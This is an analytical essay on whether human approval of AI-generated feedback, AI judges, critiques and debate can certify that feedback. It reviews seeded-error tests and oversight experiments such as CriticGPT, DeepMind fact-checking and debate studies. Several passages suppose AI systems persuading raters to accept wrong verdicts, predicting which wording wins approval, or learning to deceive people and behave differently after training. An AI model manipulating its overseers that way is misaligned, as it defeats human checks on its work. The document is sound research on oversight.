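A developer can recover some of the lost information by recording the refusals. If the rates are 80% and 20% and the attempts are independent, one refusal and one approval cancel out, so a verdict approved only on its second explanation is no more likely to be right than an unreviewed one. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) finds the same pattern in solutions to maths problems, where the more attempts a model needed to pass an automatic check, the more likely the passing solution was to be false.

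Requiring more than one approval has the opposite effect to accepting one success out of eight. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, show that research findings become more credible if other studies have to replicate them. If two independent raters must both approve a revision, about 97% of the endorsed revisions are right, but only 45 of the 70 right ones are endorsed. Correlated mistakes weaken this safeguard too. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on one maths test fooled at least six of eight AI judges.

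### A sample with no errors

Suppose people check 300 randomly chosen judgments from a large dataset and find no errors. If a share *p* of the judgments is wrong and the checkers miss nothing, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%.

If the checkers catch only a share *c* of the errors, the chance becomes (1 − *cp*)³⁰⁰ and the bound rises to about 1% divided by *c*. For checkers who catch 60% of errors, the bound is about 1.7%. In a dataset the size of *Constitutional AI*'s 182,831 harm labels, up to roughly 3,000 labels could then be wrong, instead of 1,800. The developer would need a clean sample of 500 to bring the bound back to 1%.

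Veterinary researchers have the same problem when they test some of a country's animals to show that a disease is absent. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* lists methods for doing this, all of which account for infected animals that the test misses.

Checkers may catch far fewer than 60% of errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors. At those catch rates, a clean sample of 300 would give a bound of 3% to 4%.

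If checkers never notice a certain kind of error, their sample will look clean, however large it is, whether that error affects 1% of the dataset or half of it. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that no system caught were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. People may miss different kinds of errors than AI checkers do, since the physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors.

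So a developer cannot certify AI feedback from an approval rate alone, even a rate of 100% on a random sample. The developer also needs to know how often the same people approve wrong judgments.

### Measuring false endorsement with seeded errors

The developer can estimate *f* by adding errors deliberately. It takes judgments known to be wrong, gives them explanations like those the AI normally writes, and mixes them in with the rest without telling the raters which ones are wrong. The share of these added judgments that the raters endorse is an estimate of *f*.

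By the 1970s, software teams were planting bugs to test their testers, and many airports do something similar with baggage. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes a system that projects stored X-ray images of weapons or bombs onto images of real bags. Many countries require such systems, which also help identify officers who miss too many threats.

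Even without the true endorsement rate, an estimate of *f* sets a minimum on the share of endorsed judgments that are right. In the first example, people endorse 62 of 100 revisions, and seeded errors would show that they reject 80% of wrong ones. At worst, all 38 rejected revisions were wrong. That would make 47.5 wrong revisions in total, 9.5 of them endorsed, so at least about 85% of the endorsed revisions are right. With the persuasive explanations, the same calculation gives a minimum of about 72%. Approval rates alone, at 62% and 85%, rank the two cases in the wrong order, and using the seeded errors corrects the ranking.

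The estimate needs a fair number of seeded errors. If people endorse 20 of 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 29%, and at 29% the minimum of 85% drops to 75%. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *Noisy but Valid*, where they used AI judges to certify that a model's failure rate was below a threshold. Their test performed noticeably worse with estimates of the judges' error rates than it would have with the exact rates.

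Seeded errors also have to be as hard to spot as real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues note the projected threats sometimes look unrealistic, and Litvak says nobody knows how the planted errors compare with those in real papers. For AI feedback, the explanation matters as much as the error. If the AI normally gets eight attempts to persuade a rater, it should get eight attempts for a seeded error too, or the developer will underestimate *f*.

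Seeding too many errors can make checkers look better than they are, because people miss rare targets more often than common ones. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport security officers. It may be weaker for written judgments, but a developer who makes half the cases wrong may overestimate how well people will do when one in a hundred is wrong. Seeding errors at a realistic rate of 1% requires 10,000 reviews for every 100 errors, or about 167 hours at a minute per review.

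The seeds may also change how people check. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets. Only adding bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also caused more false alarms. A false endorsement rate measured during heavy seeding may therefore not apply once the seeding stops.

The hardest problem is that someone has to know a seeded judgment is wrong. In the Tarn Street example, a developer who knew about the flood could seed the misleading entry for the bridge's reopening and see how many raters accepted it. If nobody knew about the flood, the same judgment would look like a true correction, and the developer might use it as an example of a correct judgment.

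## Theory: what a human endorsement adds

Counting true and false endorsements makes sense when an AI's judgment is right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks. For example, the Tarn Street bridge opened in a particular year, and a rater's approval of an AI's answer is evidence about which year. But if an AI judge prefers a formal answer to a chatty one, there may be no fact for the rater to get wrong. Premise 3 of the endorsement argument is that a judgment people endorse remains answerable to human judgment. Whether that is true depends on what their approval contributes.

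### Three roles for raters

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for people who rate a model's answers. They can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, supply evidence, or exercise authority over how the system behaves. Coyne mostly discusses people who rate answers from scratch, but the roles also fit people who review an AI's ratings.

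When raters extend the designers' judgment, the right label is the one the designers would have chosen. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI project whose researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They tended to reject rater applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Here, an endorsement is a prediction that the designers would accept the AI's judgment, so it should come from the designers or people good at guessing what they want.

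Persuasion is a problem here if it moves the rater away from what the designers want. Suppose a company wants a chatty assistant, and an AI judge argues that formal answers are clearer. A rater who is convinced and approves the judgment has made a mistake, even if the argument is sound. But the designers can easily find such mistakes by looking at a sample, and Coyne says they have no reason to let them stand.

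Raters who supply evidence may be judging a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct. They need relevant expertise or some way to check, and *t/f* measures how strong the evidence from their endorsement is. If right judgments come with more convincing explanations than wrong ones, persuasion does no harm and may help.

Evidence can also be about what a community believes or prefers. Coyne's example is whether it is offensive to reproduce offensive words from popular music. Developers can ask a representative sample of the community, or people who know its views well. If the people sampled first read an AI's argument that a lyric is harmless, they no longer represent community members who haven't read it. Their approval may still show what the community would think after reading the argument, rather than what it thinks now.

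In the authority role, people settle a question instead of reporting on it. Coyne recommends this role for political controversies, such as whether a model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. There is a fact about who won, but refusing raises questions of democratic legitimacy. A lone rater has no special standing to decide whether the model should answer, but Coyne argues that a group can gain that standing, as a kind of "mini-legislature", if its members are a random or representative selection of the population and the developer consents to their authority.

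Legislators hear arguments all the time, so persuasion alone doesn't undermine the group's decision. Persuasion becomes a problem when a single AI system chooses the options and writes all the arguments.

Instructions to raters often leave it unclear whose standards they should apply. The InstructGPT researchers asked labellers to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne points out that a labeller could judge this by company policy, community standards or their own view. A button marked "agree" next to an AI's verdict is at least as ambiguous.

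Anthropic's trouble with evasive answers shows how much the role matters. In its early RLHF work, Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, which Coyne classes as the evidence role. On that view, the crowdworkers' preference for evasive answers was evidence about what counts as harmless. Anthropic instead treated this preference as a fault and changed the instructions for the *Constitutional AI* tests, so the crowdworkers' approval of the AI-trained model is partly a sign that the model did what Anthropic wanted.

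*Constitutional AI* mixes the roles. Coyne argues that the designers extend their own judgment by choosing the principles, while the model draws on a vast amount of text to apply them and so provides something like evidence about what the words mean. In a variant, Collective Constitutional AI, a representative outside group chooses the principles. Someone who reviews labels there checks whether the labels fit what the group intended, so approval from the group's members should count for more than approval from the company's staff.

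Coyne also warns about developers who claim to give raters one role but actually give them another. A company might say that it deferred to experts or the public while keeping most of the control, for example by removing raters who disagree with it. Some of the responsibility for harm then seems to pass to the raters, although most of it still lies with the company. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering". *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which discusses AI in government, raises a similar concern about officials who use AI to make contestable value judgments look like neutral technical findings.

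### Necessary and sufficient endorsement

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) explores how AI can improve human oversight of other AI systems. In a post about the work, Sophie Bridgers and three co-authors at Google DeepMind claimed that people are by definition more accurate than AI systems on questions of human values.

Charlie Steiner, a reader, disagreed. He wrote that people answer the same question differently in different contexts, and that someone can give an answer and then reject it after thinking about how they reached it. They might even prefer an AI's answer to their own.

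Bridgers replied for the authors that people can certainly misreport their values, for instance under time pressure or with the wrong incentives. The authors meant that something is a human value only if people hold it. If no human would endorse an AI's action even under the best conditions, the action is by definition not in line with human values. She accepted that "accuracy" may have been a misleading word and suggested calling people the source of information about human values. Steiner agreed with that.

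Two claims are easy to confuse here:

- Weak claim: if a judgment is in line with human values, someone would endorse it under the best conditions.
- Strong claim: if people have endorsed a judgment, it is in line with human values.

The weak claim is that human endorsement is necessary, and the strong claim is that it is sufficient. Bridgers defended only the weak claim. A developer who certifies AI feedback because people approved it needs something much closer to the strong claim.

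The weak claim is plausible, but it rules out very little, because someone would endorse almost any judgment. It also concerns what people would endorse under the best conditions, so a refusal from a hurried rater doesn't show that a judgment fails the test. And it applies only to values, because a fact, such as the year a bridge opened, doesn't depend on whether anyone would endorse it.

The strong claim is false for facts. The rater who conceded the date of the bridge, for example, was wrong to do so. The claim is harder to refute for values, because there may be no fact beyond the endorsement for the person to get wrong. But people also endorse things in a hurry, or with only part of the information, and later regret it. So the strong claim, too, must require that the endorsement be made under good conditions.

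Steiner doubted that better conditions would solve the problem. People are inconsistent even in settings that most would call neutral, and their conclusions shift with how an argument is framed or the order in which they read things. Someone might also regard snap judgments as an important part of being human and object to a procedure that removes them. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* similarly expects that different ways of asking people about their values will interact with their biases and produce better or worse answers. Steiner would rather have AI systems learn a notion of human values that is robust to people's inconsistency and disagreement.

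Bridgers gave the example of writing a constitution for an AI system. Carefully selected people would answer and discuss questions, and the AI would turn their answers into a draft and show how the draft would apply in various situations. The people would then criticise the draft, and the AI could object if a criticism contradicted something they had said earlier.

Steiner replied that a committee reviewing an AI's proposal is a physical system, so a good enough AI could predict its verdict. The AI could use that prediction as feedback, and if it were accurate, the committee would not need to meet.

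The authors asked how anyone would know that the prediction was accurate, or that the AI had learned the right notion of human values. They argued that finding out requires some human input. If the AI passed this check, people could give less input, although values change and the system might drift.

This answer seems right, but it supports a smaller human role than premise 3 suggests. A developer could convene a real committee for a random sample of cases and compare its verdicts with the AI's predictions, much as it might compare a reward model's scores with new human ratings. The AI would be measured against the committee's verdicts, and nobody would need to approve the AI's individual judgments.

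The comparison works best if the committee votes before it sees the prediction. Otherwise it may agree because the AI has persuaded it. An AI that predicts a committee well enough to replace it could probably also predict which wording would get a proposal approved. Steiner thought that giving control to actual people exposes it to more manipulation. The authors accepted that human control has risks, but said that giving it up does too, since AI systems might learn to deceive people or behave differently after training.

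### When the explanation produces the endorsement

Suppose a developer says its AI feedback deserves trust because people endorsed it, and those people endorsed it because they found the AI's explanations convincing. If the only reason to believe the explanations is that the AI wrote them, the developer is still relying on the AI's word.

*Technohybridism* (2026) describes a broader version of this circle, in which people increasingly choose between options that AI systems generated, from a range they had no part in shaping. The paper concludes that human validation is "not a checkpoint outside the loop". It also says people can still reject, revise or override what the AI offers, so the circle doesn't make their choices meaningless.

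An endorsement can have value even when an explanation persuaded people to give it. People can check some explanations, such as a formal proof or a citation to the right page of the council's records, without trusting the AI.

The circularity worry applies if a wrong judgment would have come with an equally convincing explanation, because the endorsement is then not an independent check. Adding raters doesn't fix this if they all read the same explanation, since that explanation may be the reason they agree.

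A developer can test for the problem without knowing which judgments are right. The developer picks a question with two possible verdicts and randomly splits the raters into two groups. The AI argues for one verdict to one group and for the opposite verdict to the other. Suppose 80% of one group and 75% of the other endorse the verdict they heard the AI defend. If the question is factual, one verdict is wrong, and at least 75% of the raters who heard the AI defend it endorsed it. If the question is about values, the raters' approval mostly reflects which side the AI took.

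If the rates were 80% and 25%, the raters would clearly be responding to more than the presence of an argument, though they might still share a prejudice. Unlike a test with seeded errors, this one doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, but the AI must argue for an assigned verdict as well as it argues for its own. Otherwise the developer will underestimate how easily the AI can persuade people to accept mistakes.

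### Conditions for an endorsement to count

Philosophers have faced a similar problem in defining what is good for a person. In 1986, Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he considered his situation with full and vivid information and without errors of reasoning. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, illustrates the appeal of such theories with someone who wants a very strong drug without knowing its long-term effects, and whose present desire is therefore a poor guide to what is good for them. In the endorsement argument, too, an informed verdict counts for more than a first reaction.

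Connie Rosati criticised these theories in a 1995 paper that Norlin (1995) reviewed. She objected that people may not care what their fully informed selves want. A blunt person who lacks empathy, for example, may be unmoved by the advice of a self who understands how her bluntness hurts her friends. Rosati also doubted that a fully informed self could exist. To fully appreciate both a sympathetic life and an obtuse one, that self would have to be so changeable that it had no personality left with which to prefer one over the other.

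Norlin didn't think Rosati had shown that the adviser was impossible. He also pointed out that her arguments apply only to full information, and that she might accept a more modest standard. Her "ordinary optimal conditions" require that a person be free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. This standard is much more useful to a developer, who can't provide full information but can give raters time and access to records.

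More information can also change people in ways that the facts don't require. Shemmer imagines a fully informed self who goes through a religious conversion that the information permits but does not require, and who now wants the ordinary self to convert too. He argues that advice must be justifiable, at least in principle, to someone the ordinary self has good reason to trust. Otherwise it "becomes an imposition". A rater who reads an AI's arguments for weeks might similarly come to approve judgments that nobody could have justified to that rater at the start. It would then be odd to say that those judgments reflect the values the rater started with.

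Access to the relevant facts must include facts the AI did not cite. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* warns that an AI system might deny a benefit claim by citing evidence that isn't in the record, and recommends grounding explanations in records that people can verify. Checking the cited records would catch an invented source, but not a real entry that misleads. In the bridge example, the misled rater needed a reason to look for the page about the flood.

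Someone arguing for the original date would have had such a reason, which is why exposure to the opposing case matters. It also matters for authority. Coyne mentions that the philosopher David Estlund compares political representatives to juries, whose verdicts people should obey both because they tend to be correct and because jurors are chosen at random. Few people would accept a verdict from a jury that had heard only the prosecution. But if the same model writes both sides, both may leave out the flood. The order of the arguments could also affect the result, as Steiner's objection suggests. A developer can vary the order between raters and discount approvals that depend on it.

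Raters also need a real option to refuse. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that someone who merely presses an approval button is not supervising an AI system, and that reviewers need the authority to reject or change its recommendations. That authority means little if raters lose pay for refusing, or if the AI keeps offering new explanations until they give in.

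A developer can also prevent refusals by choosing raters who are likely to agree. InstructGPT's 75% agreement threshold suited raters hired to extend the researchers' judgment, but the approval of a public panel chosen that way would carry almost no authority.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* suggests random audits to detect excessive agreement, for example when a reviewer approves cases too fast to have checked them. It also suggests that reviewers give their own reasons for the highest-stakes decisions. This should discourage careless approval, but the misled rater could have given a plausible reason. People who are free to refuse can also do so in the wrong cases. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues found that AI suggestions helped people mainly when the suggestions were correct.

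Finally, a developer can ask raters to record their own judgment before they see the AI's. If the question is what a community prefers, these first judgments may be all the developer needs. For other questions, they show which endorsements were changes of mind, but not which changes were improvements, because the two versions of the bridge story would look the same.

An endorsement is independent of the AI's explanation when the rater's first judgment already matched the AI's, but then the AI has added little. The AI may have added a great deal when the rater changes their mind, though the endorsement then depends on what the AI told them. Most endorsements in the recognition-production gap are of judgments the rater would not have reached alone, so a developer can't defend them as independent agreement and instead needs evidence that people who change their minds after reading an AI's explanation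 usually end up with better judgments.

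## Experiments: AI help that improves human checking

Researchers can test whether AI help improves people's judgments by using questions with known answers. They give people the help but withhold the gold label (the answer the study treats as correct), then count how often people's judgments match it. The most useful experiments report results separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong, which gives rough values for the true and false endorsement rates, *t* and *f*.

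### Critiques of summaries

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment of this kind, run at OpenAI. People read short summaries, each covering one topic in a story or article, and listed as many flaws as they could. Some worked alone, while others saw eight critiques written by a language model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. People with the critiques listed about 50% more flaws. They found at least one flaw in 78% of model-written summaries, compared with 54% for people working alone.

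Saunders and colleagues worried that people might be accepting bad critiques, since they could not tell a valid critique of a poor summary from a misleading critique of a good one. So the researchers also had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Checkers found the flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with AI critiques. The summary writers then reviewed all the critiques the checkers had listed, and judged 73% valid when the checkers had worked alone and 71% when they had help.

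The AI critiques seem to have made people more thorough without making them much more gullible. Valid critiques rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, but invalid ones, inferred from the same figures, also rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. Because all of these summaries had a planted flaw, the test doesn't show how often people would accept a bad critique of a good summary.

The model could also detect flaws that it did not put into words. Saunders and colleagues had trained it to answer yes or no when asked whether a summary had any flaws. They compared two ways of choosing the better of two summaries, one using the model's confidence in that answer and the other using how severe people found the flaws in its critiques. Using the model's confidence worked better, and the gap did not shrink in larger models. When the task was adding six-digit numbers, using the critiques worked better. The researchers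 took the summary result as a sign that the model may have knowledge it doesn't express. It may also have relied on clues such as the style of a writer who often made mistakes, without identifying any particular flaw. Either way, someone who reads only the critiques will miss some problems that the model could have flagged.

### Bugs found and bugs invented

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) moved from summaries to computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained CriticGPT, a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4, to criticise code written by ChatGPT. To get code with known bugs, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs and describe each one as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used these rankings to train CriticGPT with RLHF.

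For comparison, other contractors reviewed code without help. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around 50 minutes on each piece. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these contractors did. McAleese and colleagues thought this was mainly because the contractors made fewer comments, and secondly because they had gaps in their knowledge of particular code libraries.

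The models also reported many more bugs that did not exist. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include a real bug, but also more likely to include an invented bug or a trivial complaint. The researchers could adjust this balance by making critiques longer or shorter, but they didn't know which balance would produce the best training data.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique often deleted some of its comments and less often added their own. Their reviews were more complete than those of people working alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's. They also contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's reviews, but more than those of people working alone. So people contributed mostly by rejecting false claims. This fits the theory that checking a specific claim of error is easier than finding the error. However, people still let through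 some claims that they would not have made themselves.

McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one person had already rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second person reviewed "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave a similarly low rating only 6% of the time.

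The contrast is less clear than it looks because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, which were probably worse than average. These answers also had no gold labels, so some reviewers may have found real problems while others may have accepted false ones. The result shows that critiques change people's minds about answers that others had approved, but not how often the change was for the better.

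### Ten ways to check a fact

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both kinds of change. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct.

The researchers built an AI fact-checker from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model. It divides a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations, writes a short argument about each claim and gives a verdict. Its verdicts were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for people recruited online, who could do their own research.

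People were still more accurate on some sentences. The researchers ran the AI 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of usable runs that agreed. On the 280 sentences where agreement was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, and a majority vote of unaided people did better. When the researchers used the people's verdicts for these sentences and the AI's for the rest, overall accuracy was 89.3%. They chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences, so this figure may be slightly too high.

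They then tested ten conditions, each with its own group of about 70 people. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output, such as only the search results, only the verdict, or everything, including the AI's confidence. The results below are for the 280 sentences where the AI was unsure.

Showing raters the search results and selected quotations, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, was the only kind of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. Raters with this help were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 67.3% for unaided raters. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, accuracy was 79.3% with help and 71.3% without. When the verdict was wrong, the help did not lower accuracy, which was 64.0% with help and 61.5% without, a difference too small to count as an improvement.

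Adding the reasoning and verdict helped most when the AI was right, raising accuracy to 86%. When the AI was wrong, people did significantly worse than they would have alone. Their overall accuracy of 69.8% implies they were right in only about 45% of those cases. This over-reliance cancelled out most of the benefit.

These figures also give rough endorsement rates. Only two verdicts were possible, so a rater agreed with the AI whenever both were right or both were wrong.

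| | No help | Search results and quotations | Reasoning and verdict added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement when the AI is right (*t*) | 71.3% | 79.3% | 86% |
| Agreement when the AI is wrong (*f*) | 38.5% | 36.0% | about 55% |
| Ratio *t/f* | 1.9 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Agreement overall | 58% | 62% | 74% |
| Share of agreed verdicts that are right | 74% | 77% | 71% |

The ratios are approximate because Jain and colleagues counted "can't confidently assess" as an error, even though raters who chose that answer had not agreed with anything. The real values of *f* are probably somewhat lower.

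The display that got the most agreement also made agreement least informative, as in the invented example with persuasive explanations. A developer who chose among the three displays by approval rate would pick the worst one.

The best display also doesn't fit the endorsement argument well, because it hid the AI's judgment. Raters who saw it judged the sentence themselves, using material the AI had found, so the display improved human ratings rather than producing AI ratings that people had approved. That is much less convenient for a developer who wants people to check the AI's work at low cost. All the forms of help also made raters slower, and search results without selected quotations slowed them the most.

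The success of the quotations also depends on how the AI selected them. A program checked that they came word for word from the search results, so the AI could not invent them. The researchers trained the AI on careful human examples of fact-checking and did not reward it for persuading the raters. Even when its verdict was wrong, the quotations may have been relevant and true. An AI that picked genuine but misleading passages, like the entry for the reopening of the Tarn Street bridge, could do more harm with the same display.

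### Practice and pay

In a further round, Jain and colleagues showed the search results and quotations to a larger group and took majority votes. Using these votes where the AI was unsure, and the AI's verdicts elsewhere, raised total accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. But this round was open to people who had taken part before, so the raters had more practice as well as more help.

Later results suggest that practice mattered a great deal. When the researchers returned to the same pool of raters, unaided individuals were right 82.7% of the time across the full set, up from 75.1% in the first round. On sentences where the AI was unsure, search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the fullest display, with reasoning, verdict and confidence, lowered accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%.

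Combining the AI with practised, unaided people gave 90.3% total accuracy, almost the same as the 90.5% with search results and quotations. Much of the earlier rise to 91.3% may therefore have come from practice, as Jain and colleagues also suggest. A developer who measures *t* and *f* with new raters could easily choose a form of help that, a few months later, the same raters would do better without.

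More motivation did not solve over-reliance. In one test, the researchers offered people a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. Unaided raters' accuracy on sentences where the AI was wrong rose from 61.4% to 67.1%. But raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse on those sentences than unaided raters offered the same bonus. Carelessness therefore probably doesn't fully explain over-reliance.

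### Explanations alongside evidence

People might rely on an AI's reasoning more wisely if they could open the evidence behind it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims from professional fact-checking sites, along with a language model's verdict on each. The model was right about half of them. For each claim, people chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, and could open two evidence documents on the same screen.

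One group saw an explanation of the verdict, based on passages from the documents. Another saw an explanation of why the AI was or wasn't certain, which pointed to passages that agreed or conflicted. A third saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage.

People used the AI's verdict 73.4% of the time when it was right and 35.7% of the time when it was wrong. The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often they used it. Most people opened both documents for every claim, but explanations seem to have made this less common. In the group without explanations, 83% of people did so, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations.

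Access to evidence may have protected people from being misled by the explanations, but the experiment can't show this because Warren and colleagues gave everyone the evidence. The experiment also had no group that judged the claims without AI help, so the 35.7% false endorsement rate can't show whether people over-relied on the AI. That rate comes from only four wrong verdicts, and people might have reacted differently to another four.

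The design also affected how people used the evidence. In pilot sessions, the researchers asked whether each claim was true and set no time limit. People often ignored the AI and read the documents, which was a sensible way to answer the question. To get people to pay more attention to the AI's verdict, the researchers then asked whether they would use it and gave them five minutes per claim. A developer who asks raters to approve verdicts under time pressure may similarly discourage them from checking the claims themselves.

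Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, reprints this experiment, so the thesis does not count as a second study.

### A wider range of questions

The gains at Google DeepMind came from one task, with an AI whose confidence was a good guide to whether it was right. Xu and colleagues tested whether similar gains would appear elsewhere. They collected 1,886 questions from nine existing test sets covering specialist knowledge, factual questions, long documents and detecting deception. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model.

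The researchers left out one set of questions on which the AI was almost always right. On the test questions from the remaining sets, the AI was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer from unaided people was right 49.9% of the time. Choosing between the two answers according to their confidence was right 69.3% of the time, only 0.4 percentage points better than the AI alone.

The AI was wrong and people were right on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect method of choosing between their answers would have raised accuracy to about 78%. But the AI's confidence was similar whether it was right or wrong, which made it little help in deciding which questions to send to people.

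Xu and colleagues also gave people help on a smaller set of questions where the AI was least confident. People saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. The test set had 122 questions, so that lead amounts to less than one question.

The AI's help raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when its suggestions were correct. When they were wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. People gained mainly by adopting correct suggestions, with little sign that they became better at overriding wrong ones. This is weak support for using people as a check, since a developer could get the benefit of correct suggestions by using the AI's answers directly.

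There was no evidence that the suggestions harmed people on the questions the AI got wrong. But unaided people already got most of the questions in this set wrong, so they may have had little room to do worse.

Xu and colleagues had more success on some tasks when the AI divided a question into parts and asked people about the parts it was unsure of. This raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 on questions that required searching for facts. It made no difference on any of the three sets that tested whether people could detect deception. The researchers suspect that the AI's smaller questions were about what a conversation covered rather than whether someone in it was being deceptive, so people could answer them all correctly and still miss the deception.

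### Debate with human judges

Experiments on debate often compare it with a lone adviser, called a consultant, who argues for an assigned answer that is right about half the time.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges to answer questions about stories, using quotations and arguments from people who had access to the text. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people and 74% after hearing from one human consultant. Consultants who argued for a wrong answer fooled the judges 40% of the time.

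Debate showed no such advantage when AI systems replaced the human debaters. Judges were right 78% of the time with AI debaters and 80% with an AI consultant, and the difference was not significant. One likely reason is that the AI systems gave less useful evidence. They quoted the story less than half as densely as people did, and 35% of the material they quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters.

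Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, studied the effect of making AI debaters more persuasive. They used both human and AI judges. With AI judges, more persuasive debaters made verdicts more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Selecting for persuasive arguments helped consultants on the wrong side more than those on the right one. This suggests that competition between two persuasive systems can be useful even when either would be a poor adviser alone.

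In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on a subject where people already had strong opinions. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims about the disease. The AI debaters and consultants, all versions of GPT-4o, had access to reference sources. People gave a first verdict, could ask questions during three rounds, and then gave a final verdict.

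Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but went from 61.4% to 60.0% after a session with a consultant. Among people with mainstream views, accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after a consultant session, partly because many of them abandoned correct answers. They did this in 22.9% of consultant sessions and 8.6% of debates. Sceptics improved with both kinds of help, and debate's advantage over a consultant was not statistically significant for them.

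Rahman and colleagues report the consultant results separately for right and wrong advice, so these results also give endorsement rates. Before hearing the consultant, people held the view it would defend in about 62% of cases where the view was right and 39% where it was wrong, a ratio of 1.6. Afterwards they held it in about 84% and 63% of cases, a ratio of 1.3. Many people came to agree with the consultant, but their agreement was weaker evidence that the view was right than their first verdicts had been. In debates, people chose a given side about 70% of the time if it was right and 30% if it was wrong, and the ratio rose from 1.7 to 2.3.

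A consultant that is wrong half the time is unusually bad. If people responded the same way to one that was right 80% of the time, their final accuracy would be about 75%, well above where they started. The lone consultant would then look helpful, but the ratio would still be 1.3. Better advice alone can improve people's verdicts, even if they have become worse at telling when to reject it.

The debates also had advantages over the unaided first verdicts besides the AI's arguments. Sessions took about 11 minutes, and Rahman and colleagues did not test how much people would have improved by spending that time thinking or searching on their own. The comparison with consultants partly addresses this problem, because the consultant sessions also had three rounds and let people ask questions.

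Debate did not help in the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues. One group of raters saw two complete AI outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. These raters were right 64.9% of the time, slightly less often than unaided raters, though the difference was not significant. Debate avoided the over-reliance that occurred when raters saw a single output with its reasoning and verdict, but it also removed the benefit of AI help when the AI was right.

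This was a weak form of debate because neither side could answer the other and the researchers had not trained the AI to argue for an assigned verdict. Raters had to read twice as much text as in the next longest display, so some may have ignored it. They could also search the web, whereas judges in the story experiments depended on what the debaters quoted. Debate has helped most when the debaters gave the judge useful information that the judge lacked, and little when the judge could find the same information or the debaters presented it badly.

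### Questions without a gold label

To score people's answers, researchers need questions with gold labels, which limits what they can test. Rahman and colleagues kept claims that people could verify from reliable sources. Warren and colleagues replaced claims that pilot participants found too vague. Jain and colleagues discarded any sentence that a trained fact-checker marked as not needing assessment. These choices make sense for an experiment on facts, but they leave out much of what AI judges do in training, such as deciding which of two accurate answers is more considerate.

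The summaries come closest to this kind of judgment. Saunders and colleagues had no objective way to settle how good a summary was, and people agreed only about 75% of the time on which of two critiques was more helpful. The researchers warned that critiques may not make sense as a training signal for more subjective tasks, where people want different things. They also thought a model that lists many possible flaws might help, because each person could pick out the ones they care about.

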